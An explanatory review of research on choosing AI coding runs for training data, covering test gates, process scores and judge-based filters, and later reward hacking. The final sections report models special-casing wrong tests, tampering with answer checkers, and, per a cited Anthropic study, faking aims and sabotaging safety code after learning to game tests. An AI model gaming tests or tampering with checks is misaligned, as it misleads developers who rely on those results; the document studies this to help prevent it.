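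In *OpenCodeReasoning*, the failed runs came from harder problems than the passing ones. Gureja and colleagues avoided this difference in one comparison by using the same 41,000 problems in both training sets, with a solution labelled correct in one and a solution labelled incorrect in the other. Students trained on the correct solutions scored three points higher, so correct code appears to be better training material when the problems are the same. The labels were imperfect, since the "correct" solutions passed 85% of their tests on average, compared with 5% for the others. The comparison also leaves out problems the teacher never solved.

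Known correct solutions can help identify bad tests. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used them this way in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, while training models to write faster programs. They started from 12,275 competition problems with many human submissions. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate inputs, and the researchers drew 15 tests from each. They kept only the tests on which the human solutions agreed.

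When a supposedly correct solution failed a new test, the cause could be a bad test or a wrong label on the solution, so the researchers also relabelled solutions and dropped unsuitable problems. They ended up with 2,723 problems and 430,215 new correctness tests, plus tests with large inputs for measuring speed.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, rewarding only correctness. Its pass@1 was 43.5% after training with the original tests and 46.9% with the new ones. That gap is larger than the variation Chambon and colleagues saw between training runs, but the final evaluation used generated tests of the same kind. The new tests didn't improve a larger model, CWM 32B, on LiveCodeBench, which has its own tests. It scored 56.4% after training with the original tests and 55.2% with the new ones.

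### What results across many tasks can show

A single pass is weak evidence about how a model solves a task, but results from many runs can show how reliably the model solves it. If a model passes 48 of 64 runs, its estimated pass rate is 75%, with a standard error of about five percentage points. A model that guesses and has a one-in-five chance of passing each run would almost certainly pass at least once in 64 runs, but it would have practically no chance of passing 48 times.

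Repeated runs on one task can't detect a shortcut that passes every time, such as the divisible-by-4 rule. This kind of shortcut can be detected by running the code on held-out inputs, which weren't used to write or select the code.

Altering the task can also reveal when a model relies on memory. For example, a developer could describe an invented calendar in which every fourth year is a leap year except those divisible by 128. A model would fail the test if it wrote the usual leap-year rule from memory instead of working from the description. Developers could use such checks to find and exclude training tasks that a model solves mainly by recall.

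None of these checks shows whether the reasoning in a particular run was sound. Running the same code on new inputs tests only the code. If the developer alters the task or samples again, the model writes a new trace, and the result applies to that new run. A model that reasons well 90% of the time can still produce a lucky run, and its success rate doesn't identify which run was lucky. Even a perfect success rate wouldn't prove that the traces are sound, because a model may solve a task reliably without depending on what it writes.

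Test results can give some evidence about a particular reasoning trace if the developer has a model write the final code from that same trace many times. If the trace falsely claims that century years are never leap years, some of those attempts should produce wrong code, even though the original code was right, and a test suite that includes the year 2000 would catch them. But a model that knows the rule well may ignore the false claim every time, which would make the trace look better than it is.

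## Whether better-reasoned runs train a better coding model

Sahoo and colleagues proposed a training test of their AgentLens score but didn't run it. Other groups ran similar experiments on code in 2026. Those groups' scores mostly measure how a model searched, edited and checked its work, which isn't quite the same as measuring whether its reasoning was sound.

### A score computed from the log of a run

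Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, a paper from Peking University and Huawei, present TQS, or "Trajectory Quality Score". A program computes it from the log of a run without calling a language model. It is a weighted average of seven numbers between 0 and 1:

- Focus of the output (30%): whether the text that comes back from the model's commands becomes less varied, character by character, than it was in the first five steps.
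- Intention and action (25%): how often the model does what it has just written that it will do.
- Scope (10%): whether the model works on fewer and fewer files at a time in the second half of the run.
- Variety of actions (10%): whether the model moves between different tools, as opposed to staying in a long loop with one.
- Response to errors (10%): whether the model changes its tool or its files after an error.
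- Warning signs (10%): deductions for stopping early, making no edit, or repeating commands and errors.
- Timing (5%): full marks if the first successful edit comes between 20% and 50% of the way through.

The score for intention and action is

$$s=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{I}}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_t=a_t],$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of steps at which the program can recognise an intention from keywords, $\hat a_t$ is the intended type of action and $a_t$ is the actual one. If a model announces 20 recognisable intentions and acts on 15 of them, it scores 0.75. The program doesn't check whether the thought is true. "Leap years come every four years, so I will edit the function", followed by an edit, gets full marks.

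The component with the largest weight may reward runs whose commands happen to return little text, because short outputs contain few different characters.

Li and colleagues show two passing runs on the same task in Pygments, a library that colours source code. One took 36 steps and scored 0.78. The other took 73 steps, with many interrupted and killed commands, and scored 0.42.

A component qualified for TQS only if it usually ranked a passing run above a failing run on the same task and had little correlation with length. A passing run with a low TQS therefore somewhat resembles a failing run. Some of these runs may have passed the tests with wrong code, in which case selecting by TQS would help partly by removing that code.

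### What the students learned from high and low scores

The runs came from Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, a public collection of 258,000 runs, of which 155,000 passed their tests. Qwen3-Coder-480B generated all of them, and the student was the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B, so this is distillation. Li and colleagues used only the 38,382 passing runs that fit into 32,768 tokens, which excluded three-quarters of the passes. They then built sets of 1,024 runs with the same mix of sources and trained one student on each set with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

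| Training runs (1,024 per set, all passing) | Resolved rate | Tasks solved out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 122 |
| Random | 24.8% | 124 |
| Lowest TQS | 21.8% | 109 |
| Shortest | 24.2% | 121 |
| Fewest warning signs | 25.2% | 126 |
| Highest TQS | 27.6% | 138 |
| High TQS, same lengths as the random set | 27.0% | 135 |
| Highest rated by GPT-4o | 28.4% | 142 |

The benchmark is SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rated each run's planning, efficiency, grounding in the information the model had received, and reflection after failures. Its input included neither the reference patch nor the test results.

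Test results can't distinguish these sets, since every run in them passed. Length doesn't explain the differences either, because training on the shortest runs did no better than training on random ones, and most of the gain remained when the researchers matched the lengths.

Li and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's ratings at about $2,750 for the 38,382 runs and $18,600 for the full collection. Scoring the full collection with TQS takes about three hours on one processor core, which costs 10 to 20 cents to rent. TQS is the obvious choice if both methods select equally useful runs.

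### Which gaps exceed chance

Li and colleagues trained each student once. With 500 tasks and a resolved rate near 25%, each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75/500}$, or about 1.9 percentage points. If two students succeeded on tasks independently of each other, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.7 points.

That is too pessimistic, because all the students attempted the same tasks and started from the same model. A better calculation uses only the tasks on which two students disagree. Suppose one student solves $b$ tasks that the other fails, and fails $c$ tasks that the other solves. The difference exceeds what chance would usually produce (at the 5% level) if

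$$\frac{|b-c|}{\sqrt{b+c}}>1.96.$$

The totals in the table determine $b-c$ but not $b+c$. We can still calculate how much two students could disagree before the gap between them stopped being significant.

| Comparison | Gap in tasks | Significant if they disagree on at most |
|---|---|---|
| Highest TQS and random | 14 | 51 tasks |
| GPT-4o's choice and random | 18 | 84 tasks |
| Random and lowest TQS | 15 | 58 tasks |
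| Highest and lowest TQS | 29 | 218 tasks |
| GPT-4o's choice and highest TQS | 4 | 4 tasks |

If two students solved tasks independently, they would disagree on about 190 of the 500. The gap between the highest and lowest TQS would pass the test even with that much disagreement. The gap between the highest TQS and random selection passes only if the two students disagree on at most 51 tasks. That is unlikely, because even one model often gets different results when it attempts the same task twice.

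The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the worst-rated passing runs are poorer training material than the best-rated ones, but weaker evidence that choosing the best-rated runs beats ignoring the ratings. The calculation also covers only luck in the evaluation. Training a second student on the same runs might give a somewhat different score, and the experiment can't estimate that variation because it trained only one student per set.

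A developer might get much of the benefit by discarding bad runs. In the set with the lowest TQS, 64.3% of runs had warning signs, compared with 13.6% of random runs. But choosing runs only because they had no warning signs gained just two tasks over random selection, so those signs probably don't explain the whole benefit.

Li and colleagues also report that selection helped most on hard tasks, where the student trained on the highest-TQS runs beat the one trained on randomly chosen runs by 4.5 points. The evidence for this is very weak, because the scores are consistent with the first student solving three of 45 hard tasks and the second solving one.

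To see which parts of TQS matter, the researchers left out one group of components at a time and trained new students. The resolved rate was 24.6% without the two measures of focus (output and scope), 25.8% without the three measures of variety, timing and response to errors, and 23.0% without the match between intention and action. The researchers conclude that this match is especially important. They may be right, but it is odd that the remaining six components picked runs that trained a worse student than randomly chosen runs did. Some of the drop to 23.0% could be chance.

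The students' behaviour on the benchmark also changed. Students trained on the highest-scoring runs took 51 steps on average, compared with 58 after training on random runs and 63 after training on the lowest-scoring ones, and they showed fewer warning signs. But they didn't learn everything in the demonstrations. The score for responding to errors averaged 0.83 in their training runs and 0.19 in the runs they produced themselves, which was lower than the 0.27 after training on random runs.

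The size of the student model may also matter. In preliminary experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found no stable differences between selection rules. *Trajectory Quality-Aware Data Selection* (2026) describes a plan for a similar experiment with a Qwen model of the same size, in which runs are scored for efficiency and style after they pass a correctness check. Finding no difference at that size wouldn't rule out a benefit for larger students.

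The small training sets also limit the results. Together AI reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on its collection resolved 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified. That student isn't directly comparable, but its score suggests that a model learns only a small part of what the collection contains from 1,024 fairly short runs.

### A filter that language models revise

TQS depends on weights that its designers set by hand. In *MetaCurate* (2026), Kim, Oh and colleagues from FuriosaAI and the University of California, Berkeley, had language models write and revise the selection rule. They argue that a developer should judge a run's process together with its outcome, citing Han's *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026).

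Their filter consists of rules that a program checks, a rubric that a language model applies to each run, and a formula that combines the results. It begins with almost no content, just a request to rate how valuable the run is as training data, and improves as follows:

1. The model GPT-5.6 Luna compares two runs and chooses the one from which a strong model would learn more good behaviour. It considers the diagnosis, the patch, the checking and the efficiency. It sees each pair in both orders, and the researchers discard the pair if its choice changes.
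2. The current filter scores runs one at a time. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, reads pairs that the filter ranked differently from Luna, together with Luna's reasons, and writes three revised filters.
3. A revised filter replaces the current one if it ranks clearly more pairs the way Luna did. These pairs come from a separate set that Sol Pro can't see.
4. After twelve rounds, the final filter scores every run in the pool, and the 1,000 highest-scoring runs become the training set.

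For a set $P$ of pairs in which Luna preferred run $x$ to run $y$, the agreement is

$$C=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\kappa(x,y),$$

where $\kappa$ is 1 if the filter scores $x$ higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Agreement rose from 0.845 after three rounds to 0.912 at the end. It rose by about as much on 220 runs that had played no part in the search. Comparing pairs is much cheaper than training a model to test each filter. A rival method that did train models cost 3.5 times as much and tried three filters, while this search tried 45.

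Kim and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro attempt 1,415 software issues, usually three times each. Of the 4,286 runs, 41.1% passed. On 90.1% of the issues, all attempts had the same outcome, so test results rarely distinguished between attempts at the same issue. In this pool, keeping only passing runs mostly affected which issues remained, since it removed those that DeepSeek never solved. *OpenCodeReasoning* showed how such a rule can make a training set easier.

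Luna picked the failed run in 28.3% of its comparisons between a passing run and a failed one. Those picks are one model's judgment of which runs are worth imitating, so the students' results matter more. The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on runs from this pool and from Nemotron v3, a public dataset from NVIDIA.

| Training runs (1,000 unless stated) | DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs | Nemotron v3 runs |
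|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 53.9 ± 2.0 |
| Random | 61.7 ± 1.6 | 52.9 ± 1.3 |
| Passing runs only | 61.9 ± 0.7 | 54.4 ± 0.2 |
| Patch resembles the reference, as in SERA | 61.7 ± 2.4 (629 runs) | 53.9 ± 0.5 |
| Filter revised by training models | 62.7 ± 1.5 | 53.6 ± 0.6 |
| Language-model filter with one prompt | 62.9 ± 1.2 | 54.8 ± 2.2 |
| Hand-written rules | 63.1 ± 1.4 | 54.4 ± 0.5 |
| Evolved filter | 64.0 ± 0.7 | 56.5 ± 1.7 |
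| Whole pool | 63.1 ± 1.2 (4,286 runs) | 54.0 ± 1.6 (17,220 runs) |

The figures are the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved. Most of the improvement with DeepSeek's runs came from having a good teacher, since random runs raised the score by 7.8 points and the evolved filter added another 2.3. Random Nemotron runs didn't help the student at all, so nearly all of the improvement with Nemotron's runs came from selection.

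Training on runs that passed the tests beat training on randomly chosen runs by only 0.2 points with DeepSeek's runs and 1.5 points with Nemotron's. This fits the earlier evidence that failed runs by a good teacher can still be useful.

The ± figures in the table are standard deviations over three evaluations of the same trained model. They don't show how much the score would vary if the researchers trained again, and three evaluations are too few to estimate a spread well. Averaging the variances in the first column gives a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The difference between two means of three evaluations then has a standard error of

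$$1.5\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}}\approx1.2\text{ points}.$$

On DeepSeek's runs, the evolved filter's lead of 2.1 points over passing runs is about 1.7 times this error. The same calculation for the Nemotron runs gives an error of 1.1 points, so the filter's lead over passing runs is about twice the error, and its lead of 3.6 points over random runs is more than three times the error. The evolved filter probably did better than random selection, at least on Nemotron. Its lead over passing runs is suggestive, but variation between training runs could account for some or all of it. Its lead of 0.9 points over the hand-written rules on DeepSeek's runs is smaller than the error.

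The benefit was smaller in other settings. With DeepSeek's runs, a 27-billion-parameter student scored 74.3% when trained on runs chosen by the evolved filter, 73.3% on passing runs and 72.7% on random ones. The smaller student, trained on only 200 runs, scored 60.3%, 59.8% and 58.7%, in the same order.

Kim and colleagues also trained students on the runs that the filter chose at successive stages of its development. As the filter's agreement with Luna rose, the students scored 62.4%, 62.0%, 63.3% and 64.0%. Scores generally rose with agreement, but four students from a single search aren't enough to establish that closer agreement causes better training.

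The evolved filter doesn't require a run to pass the tests. Its advantage over selecting only passing runs could therefore come from judging the process better or from keeping useful failed runs. Ranking only the passing runs with the same filter would separate these two effects.

### Choosing each action as the model works

Both experiments above used a teacher's runs. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model, on its own runs, with another ByteDance model as the judge.

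The judge steps in while a run is still in progress. At each step the student proposes three or five possible actions, and the judge rates each from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted criteria:

- how well the action follows a recommended workflow, which includes running the existing tests and writing a script to reproduce the bug
- how much useful information it is likely to produce
- whether it builds on earlier findings to move the work forward
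- whether it avoids errors and repetition.

The student carries out the action with the highest total, and the process repeats. The finished run enters the training set only if it passes the tests, so the rubric is used in addition to the tests.

In a second version, the student continues in three different ways for five or seven steps, and the judge compares the continuations in pairs. Differences between single actions can be hard to see, so the longer stretch makes them clearer, but it also lets more bad steps through between choices.

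The researchers left out easy tasks that the student solved in all five trial attempts. For each method, they trained on 500 runs in one round.

| Selection | Resolved rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 28.0% |
| Test gate only | 36.6% |
| Test gate, best of three actions | 39.3% |
| Test gate, best of five actions | 42.6% |
| Test gate, best of three seven-step stretches | 40.2% |
| Test gate, best of three five-step stretches | 40.5% |

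The six-point lead for the best of five actions is 30 tasks. By the earlier formula, it is significant if the two students' results differ on at most 234 tasks. If they solved tasks independently, their results would differ on about 240. Since both started from the same model, their results almost certainly differed on fewer tasks than that, so luck in the evaluation is an unlikely explanation. Luck could explain the 2.7-point lead for the best of three actions. Here too, the paper gives no estimate of variation between training runs.

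The student's habits also improved. After training with the best of five actions, it ran tests on 87.8% of tasks, up from 81.7% with the test gate alone, and averaged 32 turns instead of 35.

But the judge's prompt, unusually, included the correct patch, so the judge could favour opening the right file before the student had found any reason to. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the efficiency gain to this. The training runs then contain some information from the patch, although the student wrote every action. Generating several actions at each step also takes more computation, which a developer relying only on the test gate could use for more attempts at hard tasks.

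In a further experiment, the researchers first raised the student's score to 48.0%, above the judge's 43%, by adding 500 runs by Claude Opus 4 to its earlier training. Training the student on its own passing runs then lowered its score to 46.8%, while having the judge choose among three actions raised it to 50.6%. A judge weaker than the student may therefore still help, especially if it can see the answer. Huang and colleagues call the 1.2-point drop a normal fluctuation. If so, the 2.6-point rise isn't far outside the normal range.

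In *From Patches to Trajectories*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) also use the correct patch to select a teacher's runs for training, but they try to prevent unsupported jumps to the answer. Every line of a patch depends on facts that a solver had to discover, such as where the relevant code is, how it behaves when it runs and which conventions the project follows. Their method builds a graph of these facts from the patch and uses it to score and shape the runs. The student never sees the patch.

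In the leap-year example, a filter of this kind could check whether the model had worked out the rule about centuries before it wrote `year % 400 == 0`. If the model had recalled the line from memory, the run would fail the check even though its code is correct.

Ma and colleagues want each step to use evidence to bring the model closer to the fix, but they also want runs to be short. These aims conflict, because careful exploration makes a run longer, and shortening the run can remove the evidence that justified the edit. TQS and the ByteDance rubric reward efficiency, so using either to choose training runs could favour those that reach the answer too quickly.

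### Two checks on office work

Evidence from outside coding suggests that some of the benefit may come from checking the result in more than one way. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, describes training on office tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet and a briefing for an investment committee. A program checks exact facts in the finished files, and a language model grades aspects such as the quality of the analysis.

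The researchers selected three sets of 1,000 runs produced by the model GLM 5.3. A run needed a score of at least 0.7 from the program for the first set, from the language model for the second, and on the average of the two for the third. The researchers then trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen base model on each set.

| Selection | Agents' Last Exam | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 14.9 | 10.9 |
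| Language model only | 15.6 | 11.2 |
| Average of both | 22.1 | 15.4 |

Both benchmarks test long professional tasks. The average was clearly the best rule in this comparison. The comparison had no randomly selected set, but in a separate experiment in the paper, the same model scored 15.7 on Agents' Last Exam after training on about 1,000 random runs. Neither check alone did better than random selection on that benchmark, although the random runs may have come from a different mix of agent frameworks.

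Averaging the scores made a surprisingly large difference, given that the average still accepts a run with 0.5 on one check and 0.9 on the other. The paper reports one trained model per rule and one attempt per task, so the finding needs repeating. It also provides little evidence about reasoning, because both checks grade only the finished files. If repeated tests confirm the finding, it would support using better checks on results as much as it would support using process scores.

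### The size of the effect

The next table compares the test gate with the best process-based selection in each experiment on code. For the students trained on DeepSeek's and Nemotron's runs, the runs selected by process didn't have to pass the tests.

| Student | Whose runs | Test gate | Best process-based selection | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-Coder-480B's | 24.8% | 28.4% | 3.6 |
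| Qwen 3.5 9B | DeepSeek V4 Pro's | 61.9% | 64.0% | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Nemotron v3 | 54.4% | 56.5% | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | DeepSeek V4 Pro's | 73.3% | 74.3% | 1.0 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | Its own | 36.6% | 42.6% | 6.0 |
| Seed-OSS 36B, stronger start | Its own | 46.8% | 50.6% | 3.8 |

All six comparisons show a gain, which would be unusual if process scores made no difference. But the table probably overstates the gains, since it reports the best of several methods, and most of the comparisons come from researchers testing their own method. A reasonable estimate for a single round of training is a gain of one to four points. The ClawTrack experiment found a larger gain of eight or nine points out of 100 from selection by process score, but on mostly non-coding tasks.

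Effects of this size are hard to measure with 500 tasks. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between two students' resolved rates and $d$ the share of tasks on which they disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, researchers need about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{\delta^2}$$

tasks. With a difference of 2.5 points and disagreement on 20% of tasks, that comes to about 2,500 tasks, five times as many as SWE-bench Verified has. They would also need to train several students under each rule.

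One round is also weak evidence about self-training over several rounds, because a small advantage could grow. Suppose 40% of a model's runs are sound at first, and sound runs are 1.2 times as likely to pass as the others. Under the earlier assumptions, four rounds of the test gate raise the sound share to 58%. If a process score also keeps sound runs at twice the rate of lucky ones, the share after four rounds is 96%.

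The advantage could also disappear. A model trained repeatedly on highly rated runs may learn habits that raise its ratings, such as announcing each action before taking it, without reasoning any better. Its runs may also become more alike, which would make the score less useful for choosing between them. On hard tasks, a strict filter might leave almost no runs to train on.

Researchers could settle whether better-reasoned runs train a better coding model by starting several copies of one model on the same tasks and selecting each copy's training runs by a different rule: passing the tests, passing stronger tests, or passing the tests and then scoring well on a process score. Each copy would train on the same number of its own runs per round, with the same mix of easy and hard tasks, for at least four rounds. The researchers would then measure how many new tasks each copy resolves under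 stricter tests. They would also have people or a different judge rate the reasoning, because the score used to select the runs can't also be evidence that the reasoning improved.

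## What a model learns from the reasoning in runs that passed

The experiments in the last section evaluated a training set by how many benchmark tasks the student model solved after training on it. A student can score well and still learn a bad habit that the benchmark tasks don't trigger.

Suppose the tests for the leap-year function mistakenly expect True for 1900. A model notices the mistake, considers adding a special case for 1900 so that the tests pass, and then writes the correct rule anyway. A developer who reads only the code would gladly train on this run. But the trace also shows the model considering how to satisfy a wrong test, and a model trained on it may act on that thought in another task.

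*Test-gaming* is writing code that passes the tests without solving the task. Most papers call it "reward hacking". "Special-casing" is adding a branch for one tested input, as in the 1900 example.

### Honest code from a prompt that encouraged gaming

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a model can learn test-gaming from runs that contain none. They used coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so that only special-cased code could pass them all. The experiment had three steps:

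1. GPT-4o-mini attempted the problems with an instruction to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It did so in 28% of attempts.
2. The researchers sampled ten attempts per problem and kept honest ones. A language model judged which attempts were special-cased, and the researchers then checked the kept runs by hand.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the kept runs, with the instruction removed from the prompt.

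This is self-training with a filter based only on the final code. The filter is much better than one based on test results, which would have kept the runs that special-cased the incorrect test and discarded the runs that didn't, because code without special-casing fails that test.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model gamed the tests significantly more often than before training, while a control model trained on honest runs with the instruction left in the prompt gamed them less often. Training on the honest runs with the instruction removed produced nearly as much gaming as ordinary training on gamed runs alone.

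Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning traces. A language model checked the traces in the training set and found that 50% mentioned a test case, 32% stated an aim to pass the tests and 20% identified one of the tests as wrong. In one trace, the tests gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model solving the problem noted that the answer should be 0 and that it could add conditions to work around the wrong expectation, then wrote `min(x, y, z)`. Another trace came from a lucky run, in which the model decided to return the first of three numbers in some cases to match a wrong test, but wrote code that correctly returns the largest.

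These counts cover only the training set, so they don't show how much the instruction changed the traces. Aiming to pass the tests can also be innocent, since any programmer does that.

### Whether the traces carry the habit

Subliminal learning, rather than the reasoning in the traces, might explain the gaming. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from code or reasoning filtered to remove signs of those traits, but only when the two shared a base model. To test this explanation, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest runs. Gaming rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed a lot to begin with. But in every model, gaming ended higher when the researchers removed the instruction than when they left it in. They conclude that the effect isn't purely subliminal, though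 subliminal learning may add to it in GPT-4o-mini.

Self-training always meets the condition in *Subliminal Learning*, because the student and the teacher are the same model. A trait might therefore pass to the student even if a filter checks every trace.

A simple calculation shows how training on honest code can raise gaming in one model and lower it in another. Let $m$ be the share of traces that consider gaming the tests, $u$ the chance that the model then does so, and $v$ the chance that it does so after any other trace. The overall rate of gaming is

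$$G=m\,u+(1-m)\,v.$$

Training on honest runs lowers $u$ and $v$, since every example ends in honest code. Training on traces from a prompt that encouraged gaming moves $m$ towards its value in those traces, which may be higher or lower than the student's own.

In a hypothetical example, $u$ falls from 60% to 40%, $v$ falls from 2% to 1%, and $m$ ends at 32% regardless of its starting value.

| | Traces that consider gaming | Gaming before training | Gaming after training |
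|---|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely considers it | 10% → 32% | 7.8% | 13.5% |
| Model that often considers it | 60% → 32% | 36.8% | 13.5% |

This matches the pattern across the OpenAI models, but it isn't proof. If the model learns the habit from the traces, training on the code alone should remove most of the increase. The researchers agreed in the discussion below their post that this experiment would be valuable, but they had not run it.

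### Objections and replies

One reader doubted that the training set was clean, since a language model judge had done the first round of filtering. The researchers replied that the set contained only 146 runs, so they could read many of them. They had also searched the traces for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picks one of two programs and no judge is needed. The multiple-choice result is the better reply, because a few missed runs would be 1% or 2% of the training set, and later work found that even so small a share can matter.

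Another reader suspected that the published traces were unusually bad and asked for random examples. The researchers drew ten and considered two as suspicious as the published ones, one borderline and seven not suspicious. If that sample is typical, a minority of the traces had a surprisingly large effect.

Filtering could also produce suspicious traces by itself. Some problems are hard to game, so a model may talk about gaming them and then write honest code for lack of a good alternative. If the filter mostly removes problems that are easy to game, such traces become more common in what remains. The researchers answered that ten attempts per problem usually gave them an honest run even where gaming was common. This reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because an honest run on an easily gamed problem may still be unusual.

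The comparison with training on gamed runs seems misleading, because that training kept the instruction to game the tests in the prompt. A model trained that way can learn to game the tests when told to, which makes it less likely to do so without the instruction. The researchers found the most gaming when they trained on gamed runs with the instruction removed.

### How close this is to ordinary self-training

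In ordinary self-training, the model sees the same prompt when it writes a run and when it trains on it. The control also kept the prompt the same, and gaming fell. So the experiment is not evidence that ordinary self-training on honest runs teaches a model to game tests. The researchers think the change of prompt is almost certainly not why today's leading models game tests.

But developers sometimes change the prompt between the two stages. Zelikman and colleagues removed the hinted answers before training in STaR, and Fithian and colleagues removed the model's earlier solutions. Neither prompt encouraged gaming, but in both cases the model wrote its reasoning in response to text missing from the training prompt. A developer who adds "make sure the tests pass" to get more successful runs, then deletes it before training, would come fairly close to repeating the experiment.

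The result also comes from a small set of short problems, and Azarbal and colleagues confirmed it only on this task and its multiple-choice version. It shows that a model trained on runs selected by their final code can still behave dishonestly, even when the selection makes no errors. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### When gamed runs pass the gate

A real test gate makes errors, and some of the runs it keeps passed by gaming the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of training on such runs. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the puzzle and the file that checks the answer, so it can pass by tampering with either. A separate check of the arithmetic identifies exactly which passing runs are gamed.

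Researchers collected 16,000 runs by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. About 1.2% of the kept runs, fewer than 200, passed by cheating.

The researchers then fine-tuned students on this set (distillation) and continued with reinforcement learning on the students' own attempts, rewarding passes. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to game the check during reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the models that had not learned to game it. These models still almost never gamed the check when reinforcement learning began, so an evaluation at that point would have found nothing wrong. Several began gaming it within 100 steps, and in the final evaluation Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B did so more than 96% of the time. Their share of honest solutions fell as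 gaming increased.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. To test whether the small models had been trained on too few examples, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 runs in which 5%, 10% or 20% were gamed. All three models they tested started gaming earlier when the share was higher. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two that had stayed below 20%, reached about 80% at all three shares.

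Gaming spreads this way because gamed runs pass reliably. In an example where 1.2% of a model's runs are gamed, those runs always pass and honest runs pass half the time. By the earlier odds formula, each round of a test gate would then double the odds that a run is gamed, and gamed runs would be the majority after seven rounds.

The habit also carried over to HumanEval, the Python problems Chen and colleagues used to test Codex. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, a language model judged 38% to be gamed, compared with 3% before any of this training. The 38% is approximate because the judge agreed with human labels only moderately to substantially. Qwen had tampered with the check on the puzzles, but on HumanEval it wrote code that fitted only the visible tests, so it seems to have learned a general tendency to game tests as well as one specific trick.

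### Spread to other kinds of misbehaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) is the best-known evidence that the damage can go beyond code. Khalifa and colleagues summarise it as showing that Claude models that learned to game coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated settings. The models pretended to have the aims their developers wanted, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety work, none of which would lower a resolved rate.

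The study used reinforcement learning in Anthropic's own training environments, so it doesn't directly show what fine-tuning on selected runs would do. The models also had help discovering the gaming. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists it among studies that had to prime the model first.

Fine-tuning alone can spread gaming to more serious cases. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on tasks where gaming did minor harm raised the rate of successful gaming from 28% to 78% on tasks where it did serious harm. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the gaming carry over.

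EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found a large difference between model families in how often they used exploits without being asked. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of new kinds of exploit when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

### Removing the gamed runs

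The simplest remedy tested in *Countdown-Code* was to remove every gamed run before fine-tuning. Gaming by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then stayed near zero through the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, who also removed the gamed runs and saw gaming rise. The runs that remained probably explain the different results. Removing gamed runs works if it also removes the bad reasoning. o4-mini wrote its runs without encouragement to cheat, so there is no reason to think that its honest runs contained much reasoning about cheating. The instruction given to GPT-4o-mini affected all its runs, including the honest ones.

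The puzzle also has an exact check, which most software tasks lack. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a developer needs this check only once, on a fixed set of runs, but would need it for every new attempt if they used it as the reward.

### Discarding runs and penalising them

*Steering RL Training* compares remedies for gaming the tests on programming problems where the model can override the test function. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, three times per method, with its separate reasoning stage switched off. Without a remedy, the model gamed the tests on 79% of evaluation problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also tried to override the tests.

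One remedy was to exclude each gamed run from training. The other was to penalise it, which makes the model less likely to produce such a run again. A test gate works like the first remedy, since it excludes failed runs without training the model to avoid them.

With perfect detection, penalizing gamed runs kept gaming at about 0%, while discarding them let it rise to 0.9%, even though no gamed run contributed to training. The researchers found that attempts to override the tests increased because discarding removed only runs whose solution was also wrong. Runs with a correct solution and an unnecessary override stayed in training and earned full reward.

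This resembles the result with GPT-4o-mini, except that the habit appears in the code instead of the trace and the prompt did not change. The effect is tiny compared with 79%, and there were only three training runs. But the rate was still rising slowly, and self-training over many rounds would give it more time to rise.

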